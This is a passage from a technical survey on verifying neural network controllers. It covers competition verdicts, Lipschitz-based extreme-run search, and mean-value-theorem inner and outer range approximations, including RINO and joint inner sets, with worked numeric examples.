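Some of these verdicts need qualification. CORA verified the cart-pole benchmark only for a starting box shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume. immrax treats the network as acting continuously, and the single pendulum violates its requirement under that assumption. The other three tools verified the pendulum with the sampled controller. For the attitude control benchmark, immrax's results table lists "falsified", but the accompanying text describes a successful verification.

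CORA and CROWN-Reach falsified the same seven instances. Two are the airplane and a double pendulum, where CORA and JuliaReach both enclosed the violating run. The other five belong to VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system that advances in one-second steps by an exact formula, so its simulations have rounding errors but no integration error. The pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools fix one choice, either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A violation under that fixed choice also violates the original requirement, but a proof does not cover the pilot's other choices.

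The times for four instances show how much harder proofs are than violations:

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 9.5 s |
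| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result listed | unknown, 7.5 s |

The "more robust" pendulum controller fails, but its requirement is also stricter. It must keep all angles and angular speeds within ±1.5, while the other controller may let them range from −1.7 to 2. A single run from the corner (1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3) of the starting box violates the stricter requirement within 18 control periods. To verify the other controller, CROWN-Reach split the box into 225 pieces and JuliaReach split it into 72. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour.

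No falsification in the competition took longer than seven seconds, partly because the violations lie in the places a search checks first. The time for JuliaReach also excludes the work of choosing the right corner.

No violation has been found in any of the five cases with an "unknown" verdict. Loose bounds caused CORA's verdict on the double pendulum and JuliaReach's on the quadrotor, since other tools proved both systems safe. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only for a starting box a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, which has a trillionth of the original volume. The cart-pole and docking benchmarks remain unresolved for their full starting boxes. For docking, JuliaReach succeeded after the range of initial velocities was halved, and simulations from the full box look safe.

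These results do not use inner sets. Where Sasaki and colleagues describe the evidence for a falsified verdict, it always consists of single runs, and Goubault and Putot's tool RINO appears only in the list of references. The plots in the competition report show simulated runs inside the outer sets, which gives a rough idea of how loose the outer sets are but no guaranteed measure.

### Searching for the extreme runs

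Single runs can also give both lower and upper bounds on a state variable, if one searches for its smallest and largest final values. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool for this search. DeepNNC treats the value of one state variable at time t as a function φ of the initial state. It only needs to run the loop from chosen initial states, without access to the network or the plant equations.

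The method relies on φ being Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a constant K with

|φ(x₀) − φ(y₀)| ≤ K·|x₀ − y₀|

for any two starts. Zhang and colleagues prove this by following two runs through one control period of length δ. Let L_x and L_u limit how strongly the plant's rate of change depends on the state and on the input, and let L_n be the Lipschitz constant of the network. Over one period, the distance between the runs grows at most by the factor

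(1 + L_u·L_n·δ)·e^(L_x·δ).

Multiplying these factors over all periods gives a valid K.

With one uncertain starting variable, the search works like the branch and bound for networks, with a slope limit in place of the linear relaxation. Suppose φ changes by at most l per unit on an interval [a, b]. Starting from φ(a), it can rise no faster than a line of slope l, and it must also be able to come back down to φ(b). The two lines meet at the height

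U = (φ(a) + φ(b))/2 + l·(b − a)/2,

which is a certified upper bound on φ in the interval. DeepNNC takes the interval with the largest U, runs the system from the point where the lines meet, and splits the interval there. It stops when the largest U exceeds the largest attained value by no more than a tolerance ε. A mirrored search finds the minimum.

Global search finds the exact maximum for the network on which gradient search failed in the previous section. If the plant's next state is the network's output, one step of the loop is φ(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x in [−1, 1] and a true slope limit of 1. The runs from −1 and 1 both end at 0, so the upper bound is U = 1, and the lines meet at x = 0. The run from there also ends at 0, which lowers U to 0.5 on both halves of the interval. The run from 0.5 attains this bound, so the search stops with 0.5 as the maximum.

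When the search converges, it gives an attained value and a certified bound for each end of the variable's range, and the two differ by at most ε. Zhang and colleagues present only the outer bound, but because φ is continuous, the attained values are also the endpoints of an inner interval, by the intermediate-value argument. The method also avoids the wrapping effect because it carries no set from one time step to the next.

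The method depends on l, however, and the constant from the proof is usually far too large. With L_x = L_u = 1, L_n = 10 and δ = 0.1, the factor is about 2.2 per period, and K is nearly eight million after 20 periods. A good controller may bring neighbouring runs closer together, but the formula does not capture this because it uses only the sizes of the constants. DeepNNC therefore estimates l from the runs by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring sample points by a safety factor r > 1. A refined version gives more weight to slopes near the interval in question.

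Such an estimate can be too small. In the example, the first two runs both end at 0, so the steepest observed slope is 0. The formula as written then gives l = 0 and U = 0, and the search stops at once with the range [0, 0], although the true maximum is 0.5. The paper proves that DeepNNC's outer bound is sound even if one interrupts the search, but the proof assumes that l is at least the true slope limit. The argument that the estimate is large enough holds only in the limit of infinitely many sample points. Without a certified l, the outer bound is an estimate. The inner interval does not depend on l, though a rigorous version would have to enclose the runs at its two ends.

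The second weakness is that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain starting variables. DeepNNC nests the searches, so each evaluation in the search over the first variable requires a complete search over all the others. With ten evaluations per variable, two variables take 100 runs and six take a million. The errors of the nested searches also add up. The airplane has six uncertain variables, and the researchers restricted each to [0.9, 1], which leaves a millionth of the full box. The resulting bounds lay outside the safe range, so the researchers concluded that the airplane is unsafe. The validated run in JuliaReach starts from the same corner of the box, and that single run proves that the airplane is unsafe.

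On six smaller benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds. On average, it was 768 times faster than ReachNN\*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock, three tools published between 2018 and 2021. Its sets were also tighter. On two benchmarks with a sigmoid controller, they had areas of 7.8 and 3.5, compared with 21 and 3.7 for Verisig 2.0. Zhang and colleagues described DeepNNC's areas as "slightly larger" than the convex hull of the end points of 1,000 runs, but in their table they are between 1.8 and 26 times as large. The hull only approximates the reachable set, since it can miss reachable states and include unreachable ones between the sampled points.

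Most later tools use other methods, and none of the four entrants in 2026 uses a Lipschitz search. DeepNNC was compared with older tools, so its speed advantage does not carry over to the current ones. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the plant and network over one time step as a single function, bounds each state variable by linear bound propagation, and repeats the procedure from the resulting set. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) combines the same kind of bounds with Taylor models. It requires the network's upper and lower linear bounds to have the same slope, so that the output is again a Taylor model and keeps its dependence on the state.

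*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) derives closed formulas for upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant, avoiding computationally intensive optimisation. These bounds would give DeepNNC a certified L_n, but the product over all control periods would still make K grow exponentially.

### What a run, an interval and a joint set prove

A validated run that violates the requirement is called a witness. One witness is enough to prove that a system is unsafe, even if the requirement involves several variables. In the cruise control benchmark, for example, a run gives both cars' positions and speeds at the same instant, so it can prove that the cars were too close. Separate inner intervals for each variable cannot prove this. A witness also gives the engineer an initial state to replay, but it does not show how many other initial states fail or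 how far the worst run goes beyond the limit.

An inner interval can prove a violation even when no computed run shows one, which matters when the unsafe values lie in the middle of the range. Suppose a near collision means that another aircraft is within 100 feet, and two runs from the same connected set of starts end with that aircraft 150 feet above and 150 feet below. Neither run is a violation, but if the final altitude depends continuously on the start, some start in between must lead to a near collision. Bisecting the line between the two starts will find one. This reasoning fails in VerticalCAS because the controller picks one of nine advisories, and the final altitude can jump across the unsafe zone where the advisory changes.

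When an unsafe region spans several dimensions, two runs that pass on either side of it don't prove that a run between them enters it. If one run takes a robot past the left side of an obstacle and another past the right, the runs in between may go around the obstacle or stop in front of it. In the attitude control benchmark, the unsafe set limits all six state variables at once, so proving a violation without a witness would require a joint inner set that intersects the unsafe set.

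## Inner and outer bounds from the mean-value theorem

A single run of the system shows that one state is reachable. The mean-value theorem uses a function's value at one point and bounds on its derivatives to give both an inner and an outer approximation of its range. The function can be a network, one step of the closed loop, or the map from the starting state to the state at time t. The basic theorem requires the function to have a single output and continuous derivatives.

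### One value and a range of slopes

Let f be such a function on a box with centre c and radii r₁, …, r_m, so that input i ranges from c_i − r_i to c_i + r_i. Suppose the interval F₀ = [F₀⁻, F₀⁺] contains the value f(c). Suppose also that everywhere in the box, the absolute value of the partial derivative of f with respect to input i lies between d_i and D_i. Then

- the outer approximation is [F₀⁻ − Σ D_i r_i, F₀⁺ + Σ D_i r_i], and
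- the inner approximation is [F₀⁺ − Σ d_i r_i, F₀⁻ + Σ d_i r_i].

The upper derivative bounds limit how far f can move away from f(c), and the lower ones guarantee how far it does move.

With one input, the proof is short. By the mean-value theorem, every x in the interval has a point ξ between c and x with

f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c).

Since |f′(ξ)| ≤ D and |x − c| ≤ r, every value of f is within D·r of f(c), which proves the outer bound. For the inner bound, suppose d > 0. A continuous derivative that is never zero cannot change sign, so f either increases or decreases on the whole interval. If it increases, then f(c + r) ≥ f(c) + d·r and f(c − r) ≤ f(c) − d·r, and by the intermediate value theorem f takes every value in between. The decreasing case is symmetric. If d = 0, the formula gives at most the single value f(c).

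F₀ allows for rounding and integration errors in computing f(c). The inner interval's upper bound is computed from the lower end of F₀ and its lower bound from the upper end, so the interval is valid wherever f(c) lies within F₀. With several inputs, the same argument works along a straight line from c. Each input with d_i > 0 moves to whichever end of its range raises f, adding at least d_i r_i to f, while the other inputs stay at the centre.

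Goubault and Putot's lecture slides, *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, credit the theorem to 2012 work by Goldsztejn. The theorem explains the inner approximation [2.25, 5.25] of x² − x on [2, 3] from the first section. The value at the centre is 3.75, the radius is 0.5, and the derivative 2x − 1 lies between 3 and 5. Multiplying the radius by the smallest derivative gives the inner interval 3.75 ± 1.5. Multiplying it by the largest gives the outer interval 3.75 ± 2.5, or [1.25, 6.25], which is tighter than the [1, 7] from interval arithmetic.

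The inner bound is computed entirely from outer enclosures of one function value and some derivatives, which any tool that rounds outward can supply. Wider enclosures enlarge the outer interval and shrink the inner one, but both remain correct.

### Disturbances shrink the range

The mean-value theorem also bounds the robust range, the values that f can reach under every disturbance. Divide the inputs into disturbances w, which count "for all", and free inputs u, which count "there exists" and may depend on w. The theorem, as stated by Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, gives these bounds:

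- outer: [F₀⁻ − Σ_u D_i r_i + Σ_w d_i r_i, F₀⁺ + Σ_u D_i r_i − Σ_w d_i r_i]
- inner: [F₀⁺ − Σ_u d_i r_i + Σ_w D_i r_i, F₀⁻ + Σ_u d_i r_i − Σ_w D_i r_i]

Here Σ_u runs over the free inputs and Σ_w over the disturbances. For a fixed disturbance, the free inputs reach some interval of values. Changing the disturbance shifts this interval, and a robust value must lie in it for every disturbance. The inner bound therefore uses the largest possible shift, D_i r_i, and the outer bound uses only the shift that is certain, d_i r_i. If the disturbances have more effect than the free inputs, a bound's lower end exceeds its upper end, and the bound is an empty interval.

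Goubault and Putot illustrate this in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances* with f(w, u) = u² − 2w, where both inputs lie in [2, 3]. The value at the centre is 1.25. The derivative with respect to w has absolute value 2, and the derivative with respect to u lies between 4 and 6.

| Role of w | Inner | True | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
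| Free, like u | [−1.75, 4.25] | [−2, 5] | [−2.75, 5.25] |
| Disturbance | [0.25, 2.25] | [0, 3] | [−0.75, 3.25] |

Their version of the theorem requires bounds on the derivative with respect to w only where u is at its centre. The 2026 version uses bounds over the whole box, which is simpler but can be looser.

The 2026 paper also uses the robust inner bound to prove that p² − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) lies between −1/4 and 1/4 for every p in [0, 1/4] and every x in the box [17/18, 19/18]. Goubault and colleagues subtract a new variable z with range [−1/4, 1/4] from this expression and check that, for all x and p, there exists a z that makes the difference zero. The difference at the centre is 1/64, about 0.016. The variable z widens the inner interval by 0.25 on each side, while x and p shrink it by 0.130 and 0.0625, leaving about [−0.042, 0.073]. This interval contains zero, so the condition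 holds throughout the box.

Some questions have more than two layers of quantifiers, such as whether some control works for all disturbances at some moment. Goubault and Putot treat these as a game and work from the innermost quantifier outwards. For the outer bound, each "there exists" widens the interval by its largest contribution and each "for all" shrinks it by its smallest. The inner bound uses the smallest contribution for widening and the largest for shrinking. The calculation stops if the interval becomes empty.

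### The gap at each end

Subtracting the inner upper end from the outer upper end gives

gap = (F₀⁺ − F₀⁻) + Σ (D_i − d_i) r_i,

where the sum runs over all inputs, and the lower end gives the same result. Disturbances and free inputs contribute in the same way, because in both cases one approximation uses D_i and the other uses d_i. In the table above, the gap is (6 − 4) · 0.5 = 1 in both rows. The disturbance contributes nothing because its derivative is constant.

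The formula has no term for the size of the true range, so a narrow range can have a wide gap. The inner interval is non-empty only if

2 Σ_u d_i r_i − 2 Σ_w D_i r_i ≥ F₀⁺ − F₀⁻.

An input whose derivative interval contains zero has d_i = 0. If it is a free input, it adds nothing to the inner interval but still adds D_i r_i to each side of the outer one. If every free input has d_i = 0, the inner interval contains at most the single value f(c), and it is empty if F₀ has any width. For example, the derivative of x² on [−1, 1] ranges from −2 to 2, so the outer interval is [−2, 2] and the inner one is {0}, while the true range is [0, 1].

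Empty inner intervals are common in closed loops. In Goubault and Putot's results for ten test cases with neural controllers, the tool RINO found a non-empty inner interval at the final time for only 11 of the 28 state variables. A good controller makes the problem worse because it steers different initial states towards the same state. The final state then barely depends on the initial one, so even a small error in the derivative bounds is enough to make them include zero.

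One remedy is to compute the inner bound on a smaller part of the input box, since every value reached from the smaller box is also reached from the full one. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* recommends removing regions where derivatives are close to zero or vary strongly. For x² restricted to inputs from 0.5 to 1, the centre value is 0.5625 and the derivative is at least 1, which gives the inner interval [0.3125, 0.8125]. The outer bound must still cover every value reached from the full box.

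### A loop with one tanh neuron

Consider a plant with a single state x whose controller subtracts 0.5·tanh(x) at each step. One step of the closed loop is

f(x) = x − 0.5·tanh(x), with x in [0, 1].

The derivative is f′(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·tanh²(x), which rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.790 at x = 1. At the centre, f(0.5) = 0.269. With a radius of 0.5, the inner interval is 0.269 ± 0.250 and the outer one is 0.269 ± 0.395:

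[0.019, 0.519] ⊆ [0, 0.619] ⊆ [−0.126, 0.664].

The gap between the inner and outer intervals is (0.790 − 0.5) · 0.5 = 0.145 at each end, but the endpoints of the true range divide it unevenly. At the upper end, the inner interval falls short of the true range by 0.100 and the outer one overshoots it by 0.045. At the lower end, the inner interval falls short by 0.019 and the outer one overshoots by 0.126. Both computed intervals are centred on f(c), while the true range is centred on 0.310, because f rises faster on the right.

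The gap comes from curvature alone, because [0.5, 0.790] is the exact range of the derivative and F₀ has no width apart from rounding. For a straight line, d and D are equal and the gap is zero.

Halving the input interval reduces the variation of the derivative within each half:

| Inputs | Derivative | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.607] | [0.003, 0.253] | [−0.024, 0.279] |
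| [0.5, 1] | [0.607, 0.790] | [0.281, 0.584] | [0.235, 0.630] |

Together the outer pieces cover [−0.024, 0.630], and the inner pieces reach up to 0.584. The gap has fallen to 0.027 at the lower end and 0.046 at the upper end. In general, if |f″| is at most M on an interval of radius r, then f′ varies by at most 2Mr and the gap is at most 2Mr², so halving the radius divides this bound by four.

The inner pieces leave out the values between 0.253 and 0.281. Since f is continuous and the two input intervals touch, f takes these values too, so [0.003, 0.584] is a valid inner interval. Filling the gap this way is not valid in general for the joint range of several outputs.

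Evaluating f at 0 and 1 would have given the exact range. Two evaluations are enough whenever no derivative interval contains zero, because f is then monotonic in each input and takes its extreme values at two opposite corners of the box. For a single output without disturbances, the mean-value inner bound is never better than evaluating f at the two points used in its proof. The bound is more useful when a disturbance pushes the output up in one part of the box and down in another, since no finite number of evaluations covers every disturbance. It is also the basis for joint inner sets.

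### Bounding the derivatives of a network

For a network, the derivative bounds come from the chain rule. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, give the calculation explicitly for interval arithmetic:

1. Pass the input box forward through the network to get an interval for the input z of every neuron.
2. On each of these intervals, bound the slope σ′(z) of the activation σ.
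3. Start from the last weight matrix and multiply backwards, layer by layer.

Step 3 follows the recursion

J_L = W_L, J_ℓ = J_{ℓ+1} · diag(σ′(z_{ℓ+1})) · W_ℓ,

where W_ℓ is a weight matrix, diag(…) is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes, and J₀ is the Jacobian of the whole network. With intervals in place of the slopes, every entry of J₀ is an interval that contains the corresponding partial derivative for all inputs in the box. Gründler and colleagues also obtain a certified Lipschitz constant for the box from J₀ by taking the largest absolute value of each entry, adding these up along each row and choosing the largest sum.

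The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1 when z = 0. Its exact range on an interval is easy to find because the smallest slope is at the end further from zero, and the largest is at zero or, if the interval does not contain zero, at the nearer end. The slope of the sigmoid s(z) is s(z)·(1 − s(z)), which peaks at 0.25. Bounding the two factors separately gives a much looser range. For z in [−1, 1], each factor lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so interval multiplication gives [0.072, 0.534], but the true range is [0.197, 0.25]. Straight-line bounds have the same problem. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that combining relaxations of the separate parts gave overly conservative results, and instead relaxes the bell-shaped curve directly.

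Even with exact slope ranges for every neuron, the backward multiplication loses precision because it treats the neurons as independent. For the network h(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(x − 1) on [0, 1], each neuron's slope ranges over [0.42, 1], so interval arithmetic puts the derivative of h in [0.84, 2]. The derivative actually stays between 1.42 and 1.57, because one slope falls while the other rises.

| Derivative bounds | Inner | Outer | Gap at each end |
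|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, [1.42, 1.57] | [−0.71, 0.71] | [−0.79, 0.79] | 0.08 |
| Interval arithmetic, [0.84, 2] | [−0.42, 0.42] | [−1, 1] | 0.58 |

The true range of h is [−0.76, 0.76]. Most of the gap in the second row is therefore an artefact of the derivative calculation.

Keeping track of the dependence on x reduces this loss. RINO passes zonotopes through the network instead of intervals and also computes the derivatives in this form, so terms that share an input can cancel. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, bound each partial derivative from above and below by linear functions of the input. The difficulty is that the chain rule multiplies quantities that both vary with x, and a product of two linear functions is not linear. They use the McCormick relaxation. If a ≥ a⁻ and b ≥ b⁻,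 then (a − a⁻)(b − b⁻) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives

ab ≥ a⁻b + ab⁻ − a⁻b⁻,

which is linear in a and b. Similar inequalities with the other limits complete the bounds. Vertovec and colleagues use the method to check safety certificates that are themselves neural networks, but the mean-value theorem needs the same kind of derivative bounds.

### Why ReLU fits badly

The theorem as stated requires continuous derivatives, and RINO accepts only tanh and sigmoid networks. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the usual substitute, the Clarke gradient, which assigns a set of slopes to a kink, such as the interval [0, 1] for the ReLU at zero. The mean-value theorem has a version for such sets, so bounds for a single output can still be computed, but they are often poor.

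The slope interval of a smooth activation narrows as the box shrinks, but that of a ReLU stays at [0, 1] as long as the neuron's input can be zero. Replacing tanh by ReLU in the example gives the loop f(x) = x − 0.5·ReLU(x). On the interval [−r, r], its slopes lie between 0.5 and 1, so the inner interval is [−0.5r, 0.5r] and the outer one is [−r, r]. The inner interval is half as wide as the outer one for every r, whereas for tanh the ratio of their widths approaches one as r shrinks.

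The chain rule loses further precision because, for Clarke gradients, it gives a set that contains the true one but may be larger. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, each neuron has the slope set [0, 1], and adding the two gives [0, 2]. Since this set contains zero, the inner interval on any box centred at 0 is a single value.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) derives tighter linear bounds for products of Clarke gradients. These help most with the upper derivative bounds, because an undecided neuron can still have slope zero. Goubault, Palumby and colleagues (2021) use a different set representation in *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra*, noting that methods based on derivatives "do not apply in general".

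### Quadrature and second-order bounds

Splitting the input box tightens both bounds, but halving the ranges of m inputs produces 2^m boxes. Splitting the disturbance box and intersecting the resulting robust ranges gives the exact robust range, but splitting the box of free inputs and taking the union can lose values, because different disturbances may need different halves. Goubault and colleagues use x + y as an example, with the disturbance x and the free input y both in [−1, 1]. The value 0 is robustly reachable by choosing y = −x, but not with y restricted to [−1, 0] or to [0, 1]. The union is therefore a valid inner approximation but not a valid outer one.

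Quadrature avoids the large number of boxes. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* surrounds the centre with k nested rings and bounds the derivatives separately on each. On the way from the centre to the edge, the function crosses each ring once, so the contributions add up:

- outer: F₀ widened on each side by the sum of D_i · (ring width) over all inputs and rings
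- inner: the same sum with d_i, starting from the opposite ends of F₀

The number of rings grows with k rather than with a power of k. With affine arithmetic, the derivative needs to be computed only once. The paper's example is the derivative 4x₁ − 2x₂ with both inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. Written as 2 + 0.4ε₁ − 0.2ε₂, with ε₁ and ε₂ between −1 and 1, it ranges over [1.4, 2.6]. For the innermost of ten rings, limiting both symbols to [−0.1, 0.1] gives [1.94, 2.06].

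In the tanh loop, two rings improve the inner interval to [0.011, 0.526] and the outer one to [−0.104, 0.642]. Each additional ring helps less. Every ring includes inputs on both sides of the centre, and the method applies the same bounds to both sides, so the intervals remain centred on f(c). As the number of rings grows, the inner and outer intervals approach [0, 0.538] and [−0.081, 0.619], leaving a gap of 0.081 at each end. The inner limit is the widest interval centred on f(c) that fits inside the true range.

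A second-order version can shift the intervals off centre. It uses the Taylor expansion

f(x) = f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + ½f″(ξ)(x − c)².

The range of the linear part is known exactly, apart from rounding. Let [B⁻, B⁺] be an outer bound for the last term. The outer interval adds B⁻ to the lower end of the linear range and B⁺ to the upper end. The inner interval adds B⁺ to the lower end and B⁻ to the upper end, so the two intervals differ by B⁺ − B⁻ at each end. In the tanh loop, the linear part covers 0.269 ± 0.303. The second derivative lies between 0 and 0.385 and (x − c)² is at most 0.25, so the last term lies between 0 and 0.048.

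| Method for x − 0.5·tanh(x) on [0, 1] | Inner | Outer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-value theorem | [0.019, 0.519] | [−0.126, 0.664] |
| Two rings | [0.011, 0.526] | [−0.104, 0.642] |
| Second order | [0.014, 0.572] | [−0.034, 0.620] |
| Two halves, inner pieces joined | [0.003, 0.584] | [−0.024, 0.630] |
| True range | [0, 0.619] | [0, 0.619] |

The second-order version requires bounds on the network's second derivatives. Gründler and colleagues compute these with a backward recursion like the one for the Jacobian, and *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) derives them for tanh, sigmoid and softplus networks. In the paper on higher-order extensions, the second-order version and quadrature with ten rings were about equally precise on the examples tested. The two methods can be combined.

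The tightness of the bound on the first derivative can matter as much as the order of the method. The same paper compares the two orders on x³ + x² + x + 1 for x between −0.25 and 0.25, where the true range is [0.797, 1.328]. The first-order inner interval is [0.875, 1.125] and the second-order one is [0.859, 1.25]. But the first-order result uses a minimum slope of 0.5, computed with interval arithmetic, and the true minimum is 0.6875. Using the true minimum widens the first-order inner interval to [0.828, 1.172], which extends further than the second-order one at the lower end but less far at the upper end.

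## Carrying both bounds through time and across several variables

In a closed loop, the function to bound is the flow, which maps an initial state to the state at time t. The flow usually has no formula, but the mean-value theorem requires only an outer enclosure of the trajectory from the centre of the starting box and another of the flow's Jacobian over the whole box. Goubault and Putot's 2022 tool RINO computes both enclosures and derives inner and outer intervals from them at every time step.

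### The steps of the algorithm

RINO divides time into short steps, 0.05 seconds long in most of the experiments, so that every control time falls on the boundary between two steps. It carries zonotopes for the state, for the run from the centre and for the Jacobian. Each step has up to five parts:

1. At a control time, pass the state zonotope through the network. The resulting zonotope of commands holds until the next control time.
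2. Find a rough set r that the state cannot leave during the step.
3. Expand the state in time with Taylor's theorem, using r only for the remainder.
4. Do the same for the Jacobian.
5. Apply the mean-value bounds to get an inner and an outer interval for each state variable.

In part 1, RINO writes tanh(z) as 2/(1 + e^(−2z)) − 1 and evaluates it in zonotope arithmetic like any other formula. The controller's commands keep the symbols of the state they were computed from, so shared terms can also cancel in the plant equations.

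For part 2, let x_j be the set of states at the start of the step and s its length. The program guesses r and checks that

x_j + [0, s]·f(r) ⊆ r.

For x′ = −x, a start in [0.9, 1] and a step of 0.1, the guess r = [0.8, 1] passes, because [0.9, 1] + [0, 0.1]·[−1, −0.8] = [0.8, 1]. The Taylor expansion of order k then gives

x(t_j + s) ∈ x_j + s·f₁(x_j) + … + s^(k−1)·f_(k−1)(x_j) + s^k·f_k(r),

where f_i is the i-th time derivative of the state divided by i!, written as a function of the state. RINO generates these functions by automatic differentiation. With s = 0.05 and k = 4, the factor in front of the last term is about 0.000006, so r can be quite rough.

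The Jacobian J(t) contains the derivatives of the state at time t with respect to the initial state, and it starts as the identity matrix. The initial state influences the plant directly and also through the command, which depends on the state at the last control time t_k. By the chain rule,

J′(t) = (∂f/∂x)·J(t) + (∂f/∂u)·Dh(x(t_k))·J(t_k),

where Dh is the Jacobian of the network. This is another differential equation, so the same Taylor method encloses its solution. It is also the expensive part. For n state variables and p uncertain inputs, Goubault and Putot put the extra cost at a factor of n + p over the outer approximation alone.

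RINO computes each inner interval from the current outer enclosures, not from an earlier inner set, so an empty interval at one time does not rule out a non-empty one later. However, the looseness of the Jacobian enclosures accumulates over time.

The tanh loop from the section on the mean-value theorem shows how. It describes the plant x′ = u with the controller u = −tanh(x), which holds each command for half a second. Every control period multiplies the Jacobian by a slope 0.5 + 0.5·tanh²(x), and the program knows only an interval for x. Starting from [0, 1], the bounds develop as follows:

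| Control periods | Jacobian | Inner | True | Outer | Inner width / outer width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.5, 0.790] | [0.019, 0.519] | [0, 0.619] | [−0.126, 0.664] | 63% |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.528] | [0.013, 0.263] | [0, 0.344] | [−0.127, 0.402] | 47% |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.303] | [0.007, 0.132] | [0, 0.178] | [−0.082, 0.221] | 41% |

The ratio settles at about 39 percent because the loop is almost linear near zero. But these figures assume that the run from the centre is known exactly. If the enclosure of that run always had a width of 0.01, the inner interval would be empty from the seventh period on, because by then the interval is only 0.0078 wide without that error.

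Disturbances that vary over time add columns to the Jacobian, because the program represents them by one unknown constant per time step. Goubault and Putot report that analyzing a Dubins vehicle, a simple model of a car that moves at constant speed and steers, took 11.6 seconds with constant inputs and 428 seconds with adversarial disturbances that vary over time.

The piecewise constant form is harmless for "there exists" inputs, because considering fewer of them can only shrink the inner set. For "for all" disturbances it weakens the guarantee, which covers only disturbances of that form. This does not affect the experiments with neural controllers, which include no disturbances.

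### Joint inner sets

Since separate inner intervals do not combine into a joint inner set, Goubault and Putot divide the inputs among the outputs. Each input counts as "there exists" for exactly one output and as "for all" for the others. Apart from the error in the centre value, the robust inner interval for output i then has the half-width

Σ_own d_ij r_j − Σ_other D_ij r_j,

where r_j is the radius of input j, and d_ij and D_ij are, as before, the derivative bounds, now for output i and input j. If none of these intervals is empty, the box they span lies entirely inside the joint range.

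The proof is short for two inputs and two outputs. Let (z₁, z₂) be any target in the box. For every x₂ there is an x₁ = g₁(x₂) that makes the first output z₁, and for every x₁ there is an x₂ = g₂(x₁) that makes the second output z₂. The map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (g₁(x₂), g₂(x₁)) takes the input box into itself. For functions built from standard operations, g₁ and g₂ can be chosen to be continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the map has a fixed point, where the outputs are z₁ and z₂.

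Goubault and Putot's example has the outputs

- f₁ = 5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4 and
- f₂ = x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4,

with both inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. At the centre both outputs are zero. The derivative of f₁ with respect to x₁ lies between 6.8 and 9.2, and the one with respect to x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4. For f₂ the roles are reversed. Each separate inner interval is [−0.68, 0.68]. Giving x₁ to f₁ and x₂ to f₂ costs 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.04 on each side, so the joint inner box is [−0.64, 0.64]², inside an outer box of [−0.96, 0.96]². Giving x₁ to f₂ and x₂ to f₁ yields nothing, because those derivatives can be zero.

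Sometimes no assignment works. With the same inputs, consider

- f₁ = 2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1 and
- f₂ = x₁² + x₂² − 2.

Here f₂ depends equally on both inputs, with derivatives between 1.8 and 2.2. Whichever input we assign to it, the other may outweigh that input, so the inner box is empty. We can fix this by changing coordinates. If we multiply the outputs by the inverse of the Jacobian at the centre, each new output depends mainly on one input. The new outputs' derivatives are at least 0.85 and 0.9 with respect to their own inputs, and at most 0.05 in absolute value with respect to the other input. The joint inner box in the new coordinates is [−0.08, 0.08] × [−0.085, 0.085]. In the original coordinates, it is a parallelogram, or skewed box, with 68 percent of the area of the true range.

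For discrete-time systems, a joint inner set can also serve as the starting set for the next step. This avoids differentiating the whole run, but any precision lost at one step carries over to the next, and the analysis ends if the inner set is empty. Slides by Goubault and Putot compare the two approaches on a model of honeybees choosing a nest site, which has five state variables and no neural network. Passing sets from step to step took 1.7 seconds for 800 steps, but the result was imprecise and later diverged. Computing each inner set from the original starting box took 57 seconds for 1,500 steps and was more precise.

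### Why a set that shrinks to a curve leaves no room

A controller can make two state variables depend on the initial state in almost the same way. Suppose z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + 1.01x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The reachable pairs form a thin strip close to the diagonal. With exact derivatives, the change of coordinates recovers the whole strip. But the inverse matrix has entries of about 100, so it magnifies any error in the derivatives roughly 200 times. If the program bounds each derivative only to within 0.0025, the joint inner set is empty, although the same error shrinks each separate inner interval by only a quarter of a percent.

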